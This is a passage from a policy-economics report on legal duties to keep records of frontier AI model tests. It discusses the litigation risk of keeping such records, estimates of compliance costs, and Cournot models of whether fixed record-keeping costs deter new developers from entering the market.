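Regulators could require the tests, so that a developer can't choose ignorance. Polinsky and Shavell agree that if the government could perfectly regulate how companies gather information, it should make them disclose what they find. But regulators don't know enough to do this perfectly. For example, US rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

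Such a rule would be even harder to write for frontier models, because the relevant tests change every year. The US state laws let developers choose their tests, so a company can run an easy hacking test, give the model few tokens, and stop when the result looks acceptable. The EU Code's rules on drawing out a model's full ability make this harder.

If the record-keeping duty covers only the official test, as SB 1047's clause arguably did, a developer can first run an informal trial without keeping the results and then design the official test around what it learned. A duty to record every test of dangerous capabilities would prevent this, but the records could be used as evidence in a lawsuit, which may discourage developers from running extra tests. Requiring a minimum set of tests limits this problem, because developers can then skip only the additional ones.

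Developers also have good reasons to test their models. They need to know what the models can do in order to build safeguards, and fixing a flaw before release is cheaper than fixing it after an attack. The theory shows that legal risk discourages testing, but it doesn't show that the risk outweighs these reasons.

### What lawyers do to records

Evidence from cybersecurity suggests that legal risk affects what companies write down more than whether they test. In the United States, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Both can keep documents out of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material.

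*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others who deal with cyberattacks. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged investigators to write a final report after a breach, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases. Many of the lawyers blamed court decisions from 2020 and 2021 that had ordered companies to hand over such reports. One lawyer's clients received written reports about 75% of the time before the 2020 decision and at most 25% of the time afterwards.

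Most of the investigators said the missing reports made security worse. Companies had no list of recommendations to check a year later, and their technical staff found it harder to argue for money to fix the problems. Reports were also more common when the company had done well, so the worst failures were the least documented.

Pre-release tests of AI models are more like the security assessments that companies commission before any breach. Most lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that these assessments were hard to keep out of court. Several tried to prevent assessments that made a client look bad, and one told the assessors to leave a damaging report in draft. But most interviewees thought the danger of companies skipping assessments altogether was more theoretical than real, because better security was worth more than the legal risk. A few lawyers disagreed. These are interviewees' impressions,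 not counts of assessments that companies ran or skipped. A frontier developer could also face much larger claims than a typical hacked company.

Lawyers already give similar advice about AI. *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, recommends understanding how privilege can protect red-team results when lawyers take part in the testing. Cox (2026), in *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking*, warns companies' lawyers that "AI testing" can become an issue in discovery.

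Involving a lawyer may not be enough to keep test records privileged. Favro's *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* describes a court order in the copyright litigation against OpenAI that rejected a claim of privilege over prompts and outputs. For data breaches, Dissent's *Privilege Under Pressure* (2025) reports two lawyers' advice to assume that privilege won't cover communications with an outside investigator. Test records required by statute would have an even weaker claim to work-product protection, since the official notes to the federal rule exclude documents prepared under "public requirements unrelated to litigation".

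### Records written for the regulator

A retention duty can lead a company to keep two sets of documents. One lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that when a privacy law required a client to document a breach, the lawyer's firm wrote a separate report for that purpose instead of using the privileged one. An AI developer could similarly file a short, uninformative memo and discuss the test results frankly in conversation. The developer would comply with the duty, but an investigator would learn little from the memo.

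Paperwork can also be false. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. These reports met the formal requirement without controlling pollution. For a random group of plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. The auditors reported more honestly, and the plants polluted less. Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors, so it would be wise to have someone recheck a sample of the underlying transcripts there too.

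Transcripts are harder to tone down than memos because software writes them during the test. If the law required developers to keep them, lawyers would have less to edit, although a developer could still choose an easy test. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and colleagues suggest keeping investigators' work confidential but requiring companies to disclose specific technical evidence. A legislature could similarly require AI developers to keep every test transcript and show it to regulators, but bar private plaintiffs from using the staff's written analysis of what went wrong. Victims would lose some evidence of what the company knew, but they could still use the transcripts to prove that a bad result happened, and employees could write about it frankly.

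## What does keeping test records cost, and how much of it is fixed?

Keeping test records probably costs a frontier developer between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year, and hardly any of that grows with sales. The range is a rough judgement because published estimates are forecasts, and most of them combine record-keeping with testing and quality control.

### What the developer pays for

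| Item | When the developer pays | Would a careful developer pay anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal analysis | Mostly once, then when a law changes | No |
| Writing a frontier framework | Once, then a smaller review each year | Partly |
| Logging systems | Once, then yearly upkeep | Mostly |
| Staff who write reports | For each model | Partly |
| Secure storage | Every year, for each model's records | For the first few years |
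| Outside evaluators | For each model | Often |
| Audits | Every year | Rarely |
| Answering regulators | Irregularly | No |
| Delay to release | For each model, and more as sales grow | No |

For outside evaluators and auditors, the record-keeping duty adds only the staff time spent assembling files. Storing the files is cheap, as calculated in the previous section, but keeping them secure costs more.

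Each new jurisdiction adds to the cost of legal analysis, but the second law costs less to analyse than the first. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists differences between California and New York in areas such as incident deadlines, penalties and registration, which have little to do with how a company records a test. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, finds that the state laws and bills share core priorities with international approaches. A developer that writes detailed test records for the EU Code can therefore use those records for most of its American summaries.

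The cost of delay is the only item in the table that clearly rises with sales. If a new model would add $2 billion a year to an incumbent's revenue, each week of delay postpones about $38 million of that revenue, far more than the incumbent spends on records. An entrant without customers loses no sales, but it still has to pay its staff, which comes to almost $900,000 a week on a payroll of $45 million a year. Record-keeping alone needn't cause much delay, because staff can write most of a report while the tests are running. The tests themselves are more likely to cause a long delay.

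### An example with two developers

All the figures in this example are guesses. Suppose an employee costs $25,000 a month. A new developer spends six person-months on legal analysis, six on its framework, and 12 on a system to store and protect its test logs, for a one-off cost of $600,000. Upkeep and answering regulators' questions take another 12 person-months a year, or $300,000. Writing and checking take eight person-months per model, or $200,000.

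The entrant pays $1.1 million in the year of its first release. An incumbent that built its record-keeping system years ago and releases four models a year also pays $1.1 million a year, or $275,000 per model. Of the $825,000 difference per model, $600,000 is the cost of setting up the system, and $225,000 arises because the entrant spreads the yearly upkeep over one model instead of four. Neither company's bill would change if its number of customers doubled.

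The duty adds less than $1.1 million in costs if the entrant would have kept decent records anyway. For example, it adds $475,000 if the entrant would already have built the logging system and done half the work on the framework, the upkeep and the reports.

There is good evidence that developers already do some of this work. Anthropic kept the transcripts of its old tests, and the UK government's tool Inspect logs every test by default. But a log that engineers keep for their own use may be badly labelled, and the company may delete it once the next model is out. The law can require the company to find, explain and protect that log years later. A careless developer would have to pay for nearly all of the work, though legislators presumably wrote the duty with such developers in mind.

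### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published an itemised cost estimate for large general-purpose models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), written while the EU was still negotiating the Act. The estimate covers the European Parliament's proposed Article 28b, which The Future Society considered the most demanding version under discussion. The article would have required developers to evaluate their models with independent experts, write extensive technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and set up a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures, responsibilities and checks for meeting a company's obligations.

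| Training computation | Evaluations | Documentation and quality management | Investment in the model | Compliance as a share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €464,000 | €360,000 | €61 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €621,000 | €360,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,054,000 | €360,000 | €1,993 million | 0.07% |

For the internal evaluations, the memo assumes that a developer adds five full-time staff at San Francisco salaries to its existing testers. They work for three months on the smallest model and a little over five on the largest. For the external evaluations, it assumes experts at $3,000 a day and a chance that the model fails and needs a second evaluation, which rises from 10% for the smallest model to 90% for the largest.

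The memo treats documentation and quality management as a fixed cost, so its share of the investment falls from 0.59% for the smallest model to 0.02% for the largest. Record-keeping also falls from 44% to 25% of the compliance cost, because testing gets more expensive as models grow.

Only €20,000 to €30,000 of the €360,000 pays for the technical documentation, and the remaining €330,000 pays for the quality management system. Both figures come from earlier work on high-risk AI systems. The Future Society argues that a general-purpose model is more complicated to document but that Article 28b was less strict than the high-risk rules, so the two offset each other. That is plausible, but it means the documentation estimate for frontier models is partly based on much smaller products.

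The memo also includes the full cost of the quality management system in the cost of every model. A company needs to set up the system only once, so this overstates the cost of an incumbent's fifth model. But the total leaves out legal analysis, delay and the cost of answering regulators.

The small percentages depend heavily on what counts as investment. The Future Society counts the full price of buying the chips, because it sees raising the capital as the main obstacle and says cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out. By that count, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost €457 million, or about $490 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) puts GPT-4's training run at only $41 million, based on a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. The memo's compliance cost for GPT-4 is about $1.1 million, which is 0.22% of the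 first figure and 2.7% of the second.

Both denominators are defensible. A company that buys chips must raise the full price, but it can reuse them for the next model, so counting the full price against one model makes compliance look cheaper than it is. Even 2.7% is a modest share, though, and most of it pays for evaluations.

### Hours of paperwork under a US federal proposal

The US Commerce Department estimated the cost of reporting in hours. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that companies notify it every quarter if they planned to train a model using more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a very large computing cluster (Federal Register, 2024). The bureau would then ask each company about matters including its red-team results, safety measures and protection of model weights. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer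 and seven days to respond to requests for clarification.

The bureau expected this to take companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. It thought zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies", and concluded that the rule would have no significant impact on small entities. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

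Rinehart (2025) calculates in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that if 15 companies shared the 5,000 hours equally, each would spend 333 hours a year. With five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours. At $100.61 an hour, a lawyer's wage that Rinehart quotes from a California study, 333 hours would cost about $33,500.

Industry groups told the bureau that the estimate was much too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, but Pundi X doesn't train frontier models. Rinehart instead asked three AI models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the first year. ChatGPT answered 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic" but concludes that official estimates are probably too low. However, ChatGPT's answer was below the official figure, and the highest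 answer was about four times the lowest, which suggests that the answers were mostly guesses.

Still, there is good reason to distrust the official number. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 official paperwork estimates by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's auditor. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours. Agencies often relied on their analysts' personal judgement to produce the estimates.

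If the highest of the three answers is right and the company pays $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's article, the annual cost is about $450,000. This would be a nuisance but not a serious obstacle for a company that can afford 10^26 operations. The figure covers only reporting. To answer a question about its red-team results within 30 days, a company must already have run the tests and kept the results in reasonable order.

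Rinehart's article also has some evidence on how much of the cost is one-off. California's economists estimated that an ordinary business would need 120 hours for its first privacy risk assessment, and that later years would cost 15% to 30% as much as the first. Estimates from Claude and Grok were 400 to 580 hours for the first year and 150 to 240 for each later year, or around 40% of the first-year figure. Privacy assessments are much simpler than tests of a frontier model, but keeping records of those tests would probably also take less work after the first year, since a company only has to learn the law and design its forms once.

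### What the state bills' analyses add

Fiscal analyses of state bills are less useful here because they estimate what the state will spend, not what developers will. California's legislators addressed the burden on developers mainly through the design of the law. In its July 2025 analysis of SB 53, the Assembly privacy committee proposed a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid "over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law set it at $500 million.

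The July draft would also have let a developer reuse an answer from an earlier transparency report if its reasoning had not materially changed. A rule like this makes each report after the first cheaper, which saves incumbents money on every new model but doesn't help an entrant releasing its first.

### The figures from 2021

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs are older and concern a different category, the EU's high-risk systems. They come from a 2021 study for the European Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners. The researchers broke each requirement into activities, estimated the time each would take, and applied standard labour costs. For a system that cost €170,000 to develop, they put compliance at about €29,000, or 17% of the development cost. Documents and record-keeping accounted for €4,390 of this, or 2.6% of the development cost.

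In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a Center for Data Innovation report, Mueller (2021) used the study to reach a much larger total cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. Mueller also wrote that the act would reduce AI investment by almost 20% and cost a small business with one high-risk product up to €400,000.

*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021), the study team's response, objects that Mueller probably multiplied the 17% by all expected AI investment, although the main requirements applied only to high-risk systems, which the team assumed were 10% of the total. The 17% was also the figure for a company that was not already doing any of the required work. After allowing for work companies would do anyway and for learning over time, the study cut its estimates for 2025 by around 36%.

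CEPS suspected that Mueller got the €400,000 by adding two of the study's figures, up to €330,000 to set up a quality management system and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A company that already has such a system doesn't have to pay to set one up. CEPS accepted that these were "relevant costs" for small firms.

CEPS was clearly right about the €31 billion. The €400,000 is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how many companies already have a quality management system. Mueller counted the cost of such a system, but according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that counting it would be misleading because most companies making AI systems already had one. Established makers of medical devices usually do, but a new software company may well not, and €400,000 is a reasonable upper estimate of that company's first-year cost.

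*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) still cites both the €400,000 and the 17%. In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE puts the cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion a year. This is the same as the 2021 study's upper estimate for 2025, which covered the global AI industry. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* gives a newer estimate for high-risk systems of roughly $600,000 to get started and $100,000 a year after that, which it attributes to Germany's Federal Statistical Office.

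None of these figures measures the cost of duties on frontier models. The 17% came from a €170,000 product, and so much of the cost is fixed that the percentage can't be applied to much larger products. A few weeks of staff time is a large share of a €170,000 budget but a tiny share of the cost of a frontier model. Applying 17% to a $140 million training run would give a compliance bill of $24 million, enough to employ 80 people for a year at $300,000 each.

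### Record-keeping as a share of training costs

A simple calculation puts the cost of records next to the cost of training. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading chip in 2023. Training with 10^26 operations then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million chip-hours.

At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, and a run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) gives a similar estimate of around $100 million for training with 10^26 operations.

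If documentation costs $2 million, it adds 1.4% to the cost of the larger run and 14% to that of the smaller one. The $2 million is an assumption, and probably a high one for recording alone. The Future Society's figure for documentation and quality management is €360,000 (about $390,000), and its total for a model trained with 10^26 operations, including evaluations, is about $1.5 million. The table shows how the share changes with the assumed cost.

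| Documentation cost | Run of 10^25 FLOP ($14 million) | Run of 10^26 FLOP ($140 million) | Run costing $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| $2 million | 14% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| $5 million | 36% | 3.6% | 0.5% |

The high percentages for the smaller run matter only in Europe, where the threshold is lower. The last column is for the leading developers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that if this trend continues, the largest single runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

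Newer chips make a run of a given size cheaper, so the same paperwork becomes a larger share of the cost. Nvidia's B200 has a listed speed of about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the same numerical precision as the H100 figure. At 40% of that speed, 10^26 operations take 31 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 an hour per chip, the run costs $123 million. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers can roughly double the speed, cutting the cost to $62 million. Documentation at $2 million then adds 3.2%, more than twice as much as in the original example. The share could fall again if demand raises chip rental prices.

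Besides the final run, a developer pays for researchers, data, small experiments and failed runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts research staff at a quarter to a half of development costs. The Future Society assumes that staff cost €41 million, or about $45 million, whatever the size of the model. Adding this to the two runs gives totals of $185 million and $59 million, and the $2 million falls to 1.1% and 3.4% of the total. If experiments and failed runs add three times the cost of the final run, the shares fall to 0.3% and 2%.

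So the 14% figure greatly overstates the burden for a developer that has to hire its own research team. It is more accurate for a group that copies published methods, runs few experiments and has researchers whom a university already pays.

### Do AI tools make it cheaper?

Software such as Inspect has made recording tests very cheap. The expensive work is interpreting the records, explaining them to outsiders and checking that the explanation is true. AI models can now help with all three.

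The biggest saving probably comes from having an AI model read the transcripts. The previous section's example had 50,000 tests, each producing a million tokens of text. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for one transcript and 2.5 million hours for all of them. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, an AI model could read the whole collection for $50,000, or a random tenth of it for $5,000. It could pick out runs that crashed, runs that hit the token limit, and runs in which the tested model found the flag by accident, for staff to check. Anthropic could hardly have searched its stored runs in two days if people had had to read them all.

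There is much less evidence on total savings. Deloitte's *Turn AI compliance automation into downstream value* promotes automation for companies covered by the California and New York laws. It claims that automation may reduce costs and speed up releases, but gives no figure for the savings. It also warns of fines of up to $30 million per violation, which is ten times the maximum in New York's amended act, so the financial case for buying such tools is weaker than the page suggests.

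Deloitte also suggests that frontier developers could sell their own compliance tools to customers. This might help entrants, who could buy in a few days what an incumbent spent a year building. But an entrant might not want to run its confidential test results through a rival's software.

Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, describe what full automation would require. A program called the Inspector (unrelated to the UK testing tool) would continuously check whether an AI system complies with the law. A second program, the Mechanic, would fix any problems the Inspector found and then trigger another check. For test records, the Inspector might detect that a report leaves out the token limit, and the Mechanic might retrieve it from the log. Marino and Lane expect this to make compliance cheaper and so remove a barrier to market entry. Their paper sets out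 design goals and proposes a benchmark, but it does not measure savings.

Some of the difficulties Marino and Lane identify apply directly to test records. The Inspector needs complete information, and it can't detect a discarded run that nobody logged. If it wrongly approves an incomplete record, the Mechanic does nothing, and the company may not discover the gap until a regulator does. A developer may also need to verify an outside evaluator's results without seeing the confidential tests behind them, which Marino and Lane call an open problem.

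Someone also has to take responsibility for what the AI writes. The state laws penalise false statements, so a sensible company will have a person check the draft against the underlying results. Checking still takes time, though much less than writing the report from scratch.

In the example of the two developers, suppose AI tools halve the cost of setting up and of writing each report but leave the yearly upkeep unchanged. The entrant's first-year bill falls from $1.1 million to $700,000. The incumbent's total bill falls by the same amount, which brings its cost to $175,000 per model. The entrant saves more per model but still pays four times as much for each. The tools would narrow that ratio only if they cut the set-up cost proportionally more than the cost of each report. Shared templates and ready-made logging software could do this, since an incumbent has already paid for its own.

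## When does a fixed cost keep new developers out?

A new developer that pays four times as much per model for its records as an established one is at a disadvantage, but it may still enter the market. A firm enters if it expects its later profits to cover the cost of entry. A compliance cost keeps the firm out only if it exceeds the profit the firm would otherwise expect to have left after paying its other entry costs.

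### A model of entry

Economists often study this question with the Cournot model. In this model, identical firms sell the same product, each chooses its output given what the others produce, and the price falls as total output rises. *Entry games and free entry equilibria* (Polo, 2019) describes the free-entry version, in which firms first decide whether to enter and then compete.

Let the price be P = a − bQ, where Q is total output, a is the price at which nobody would buy, and b is the fall in price with each extra unit sold. Each unit costs c to produce. A firm that already makes q units can sell one more for a − bQ, but doing so lowers the price of its other units by b each. It therefore expands until

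a − bQ − bq = c.

The n firms are identical, so Q = nq, and each produces q = (a − c)/(b(n + 1)). The price exceeds the unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying this margin by q gives each firm's profit before entry costs, (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). Firms keep entering until this profit only just covers the cost of entry. If compliance costs F and everything else needed to enter costs K, then

n + 1 = (a − c)/√(b(K + F)).

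### Why the ratio of F to K decides the result

The duty multiplies n + 1 by 1/√(1 + F/K). The terms a, b and c cancel out, so the proportional effect doesn't depend on the size of the market or the price of the product.

Suppose K is $140 million, the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, and F is $2 million, as in the previous section. Then n + 1 falls by about 0.7%. If K is $14 million, n + 1 falls by about 6.5%. The table gives the fall for other values.

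| Compliance cost (F) | K = $14 million | K = $140 million | K = $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.4 million | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| $2 million | 6.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 14.2% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

When F/K is small, the fall in the number of firms is about half of F/K. If one firm stays out, the others each sell more at a higher price, so a small drop in the number of firms lets the rest cover the extra cost. K in the table includes only the final training run, so the table overstates the effect for a developer that also pays for its own research.

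The rising cost of training may be the bigger obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects training costs to put frontier models out of reach of startups and academic groups, but says its scenarios would be less compelling if better algorithms or advances in distributed training (spreading one training run over many sites) made huge data centres less important. Such advances would lower K in the formula without changing F.

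### Firms come in whole numbers

Suppose that (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market, is $5.5 billion, and the entry cost K is $140 million. Five firms enter. Each earns $153 million before the entry cost and $13 million after it. A sixth firm would cut each firm's earnings before the entry cost to $112 million, so it stays out. A $2 million duty leaves each of the five with $11 million, so the same five firms still enter.

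If everything except the duty is one-tenth the size, five firms each earn $15.3 million and pay $14 million to enter, which leaves each with $1.3 million before the duty. The duty costs each firm $2 million, so only four enter. The gap between price and unit cost then grows by 20%, and total output falls by 4%.

Whether the $2 million duty removes a firm depends largely on how close the last firm was to breaking even. Across the market sizes that would support exactly five firms, the duty removes one in about 4% of the range if K is $140 million and in about 40% if K is $14 million.

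Having fewer firms can be better for society. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, note that an entrant takes some of its sales from existing firms, which is a gain to the entrant but not to society. In the linear Cournot model, seven firms enter when three would be best, and 26 enter when eight would be best. A licensing fee could therefore make society better off.

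This isn't a good argument for paperwork, though, because a government can spend the money from a fee, while staff time spent on records is gone. If firms only just break even with or without the duty, its economic effect is that customers pay more, so the duty has to be justified by what the records do for safety. Mankiw and Whinston also find that free entry can bring in too few firms when products differ and customers value variety, as many users of AI models probably do.

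### When incumbents have already paid

The formula assumes all firms decide at the same time, but incumbents have already spent K. They also have no reason to raise prices just because a fixed cost goes up. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) similarly finds, in a different model, that a fixed cost common to all firms matters only if it changes which firms take part. Corchón and Fradera, in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, also find that results with free entry differ from results with a given number of firms.

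In the smaller market, five incumbents that had already bought their chips would each pay $2 million to keep earning $15.3 million, so a new duty would drive none of them out. It would delay the sixth firm, which enters once the market has enough customers to cover its costs. The duty raises that number of customers by exactly F/K, which is 14% here and 1.4% in the larger market. If the number of customers doubled every year, the delay would be about ten weeks in the smaller market and about a week in the larger one.

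An entrant's decision depends on its own compliance bill, not on how much more it may pay than an incumbent. If the entrant's bill is $4 million, n + 1 falls by 1.4% when K is $140 million and by 12% when K is $14 million, whether incumbents pay $4 million or nothing.

When a rule makes a market more expensive to enter, the firms already in it can gain. Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, estimates that the 1990 amendments to the US Clean Air Act significantly raised the sunk cost of entering the cement industry, meaning the money a firm can't recover if it later leaves. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such research, explains that existing firms gained in Ryan's simulation of established markets, because higher entry costs kept rivals away without directly harming the firms already there. Simply adding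 up firms' compliance costs would suggest that existing firms lost from the amendments.

The formula also assumes that firms are independent. Vives and Vravosinos (2024) find that an increase in entry costs usually reduces entry more when the same investors own parts of several competing firms. This may apply to frontier AI, where Google, for example, develops its own models and has invested in Anthropic.

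### Cash, delay and uncertain rules

In the model, anyone with a profitable plan can raise the money for it. A high cost of capital doesn't necessarily change the result, because an investor who wants a 30% annual return wants it on chips as well as on compliance staff. A fixed cost can keep a developer out when the money for computing and the money for compliance come from different sources, as they do for a university group that relies on donated computing time. If the group has $14 million of computing time but only $1.5 million in cash, it can't pay for a $2 million duty, even though that is only 14% of the value of its computing time.

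Delay can cost an entrant more than the records do. At the previous section's payroll, a four-week delay costs about $3.5 million. Adding this to the $2 million for records increases the fall in n + 1 from 0.7% to 1.9% when K is $140 million. An incumbent can sell its older models during the delay, while an entrant has none to sell. The entrant also risks releasing a model that would have led the market four weeks earlier but is now behind its rivals.

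Uncertainty about the rules can delay entry even if the average cost is low. For example, suppose a firm in the smaller market expects to keep $1.3 million before paying for compliance, and the duty is equally likely to cost $0.2 million or $2.2 million. If the firm enters now, it makes about $80,000 on average. If it waits until the regulator explains the rule, and then enters only if the cost is low, it makes about $540,000 on average (ignoring any sales it loses by waiting). So it waits, although it would have entered at once if it had known the duty would cost $1.2 million. A regulator could avoid this delay at little expense by publishing a sample record that it would accept.

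### When firms choose how much to spend

The analysis so far treats K as an entry cost that developers cannot choose. In practice, frontier developers choose how much to spend on research and computing, and they spend more when the potential reward is larger. Polo shows that this spending can limit the number of firms however low the other entry costs are.

Polo's example is about advertising, but he applies the same reasoning to research and development. The price is fixed, and a firm's market share depends on how much it spends compared with its rivals. Suppose customers are fairly responsive, and a firm that spends 10% more than a rival sells about 12% more (an exponent of 1.22 in Polo's formula). The market yields $10 billion before research spending. With five firms, each earns $2 billion, spends $1.95 billion on research and keeps $48 million. With six, each would lose $28 million,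 even if compliance were free. Doubling the market wouldn't make a sixth firm profitable, because research spending would double too.

A $2 million duty has no effect on the number of firms in this example. Frontier AI is probably closer to this example than to a market with a set entry cost, at least among developers competing to have the best model. A developer of a cheaper model for a particular use isn't part of that competition, so the ratio of F to K is a better guide to whether it will enter.

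### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its rivals enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a dominant firm with many small competitors. When the competitors' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more for the same output. It is sure to gain if the price rises by more than its own average cost.

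For example, suppose a firm with half the market faces a rule that adds $1 to its average cost per subscription and $3 to its rivals' cost of supplying one more subscription. Suppose too that the rivals expand their supply by 1% when the price rises by 1%. The firm can then sell the same number of subscriptions at a price 3/(1 + 2e) dollars higher, where e is the percentage fall in total market sales when the price rises by 1%. If e is 0.5, the price rises by $1.50 and the firm gains. If e is 1.5, the price rises by only $0.75, which doesn't cover the extra $1 of cost.

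Keeping test records adds almost nothing to the cost of supplying one more subscription, so the duty would have to affect the market by discouraging entry. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) argues that potential entrants are easier to target with a harmful rule than established rivals, which will spend a lot to protect what they have already invested. Potential entrants have less to lose, so they will fight the rule less hard.

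*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) analyzes the case closest to record-keeping. It shows that a firm can gain from an increase in fixed costs even if its own rise by as much as its rivals' or more. For the firm to gain, the increase must exclude a rival, and the extra profit from having one fewer rival must exceed the firm's own extra cost.

In the $5.5 billion market, the $2 million duty excludes nobody and costs each of the five firms $2 million. A $13 million duty would keep out the fifth firm. The other four would then earn $220 million each before entry costs and keep $67 million, compared with $13 million without any duty. Incumbents who wanted to exclude rivals from this market would therefore do better to lobby for an expensive rule than for a cheap record-keeping duty, and Hviid and Olczak warn that firms have an incentive to "gold-plate" regulation. In the market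 a tenth of the size, the $2 million duty is enough to keep out the fifth firm, and each of the remaining four keeps $6 million instead of $1.3 million.

Incumbents can benefit from a rule without having caused it. Salop and colleagues note that the same rule can protect consumers and enrich producers, and that there was little decisive evidence on whether consumer protection or producer gain was the more important explanation. They suggest that a desire to exclude rivals can't explain a rule that couldn't plausibly raise rivals' costs enough to be profitable, though a rule that could do so may still have another explanation.

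### How documentation can help an entrant

In the $5.5 billion market, a 1.3% fall in an entrant's expected earnings does as much harm as the $2 million duty. Customers' willingness to try a new supplier can therefore easily matter more than the cost of records. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) lists compliance costs as a factor that can reinforce concentration in AI, but its model of customer lock-in is based on switching costs, the expense of moving to another supplier.

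An unknown developer also has to convince buyers that its model is good. Suppose a bank would pay $10 million for a reliable model and $2 million for an unreliable one. The bank trusts an incumbent with a long record, but it thinks a newcomer's model is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so it offers the newcomer $6 million. A newcomer that can prove its model is reliable can charge this one customer $4 million more, twice the cost of the duty.

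A new developer could publish its test results voluntarily, but a bank would struggle to interpret a score without knowing, for example, what counted as success. A common format makes scores easier to compare, and penalties for false statements make them easier to believe. A shared record can also save work. If each of 50 customers would otherwise send its own questionnaire, and each questionnaire took two weeks to complete for an employee who costs $300,000 a year, one record that all the customers accepted would save the developer almost $600,000.

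Salop and colleagues set aside the possibility that a costly rule also improves the product and so increases demand, which would raise a in the entry formula. To fully offset the $2 million duty, better documentation would have to raise a − c by 0.7% if K is $140 million and by 6.9% if K is $14 million. The smaller increase seems achievable for sales to banks and hospitals. It is less likely for sales to customers who use a model to draft emails, since they can judge the model by trying it.

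The benefit also depends on buyers seeing the record. A Model Report does nothing for a newcomer's reputation if only the EU's AI Office sees it. A developer whose tests went badly will rightly lose sales.

### Rules that bind only large firms

Most of the duties in the US state laws apply only to large developers. A fixed cost that only large firms pay lowers their profits, but unless one of them leaves the market, it doesn't change their prices and so doesn't make room for other firms. Polo explains that if a rule instead raises the large firms' cost per unit, they produce less and small entrants fill the gap until total output and the price return to their original levels.

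A rule can also help entrants by making incumbents' products less attractive. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, model an incumbent that has to meet a stricter safety standard than a newcomer because the public and regulators watch it more closely. They assume that training a model to be safer makes it perform somewhat worse. The newcomer can then match the incumbent's performance with much less data, and would need only a finite amount even if the incumbent had unlimited data.

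This advantage shrinks quickly as the two standards converge. With settings based on language models, halving the gap between the standards multiplies the data the newcomer needs by about eight, or by 15 or more once the standards are close. An exemption for small developers would therefore help them most if the rules for large developers were much stricter.

Jagadeesan and colleagues use linear regression, a simple statistical model, so their numbers are only a rough guide to real AI systems. Their mechanism applies only indirectly to test records, because recording a test result doesn't make a model perform worse. It could operate if published results led customers or regulators to demand more caution from incumbents than from newcomers. Newcomers would then gain market share partly by selling less safe models.

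## What happened to entry when other industries faced similar duties?

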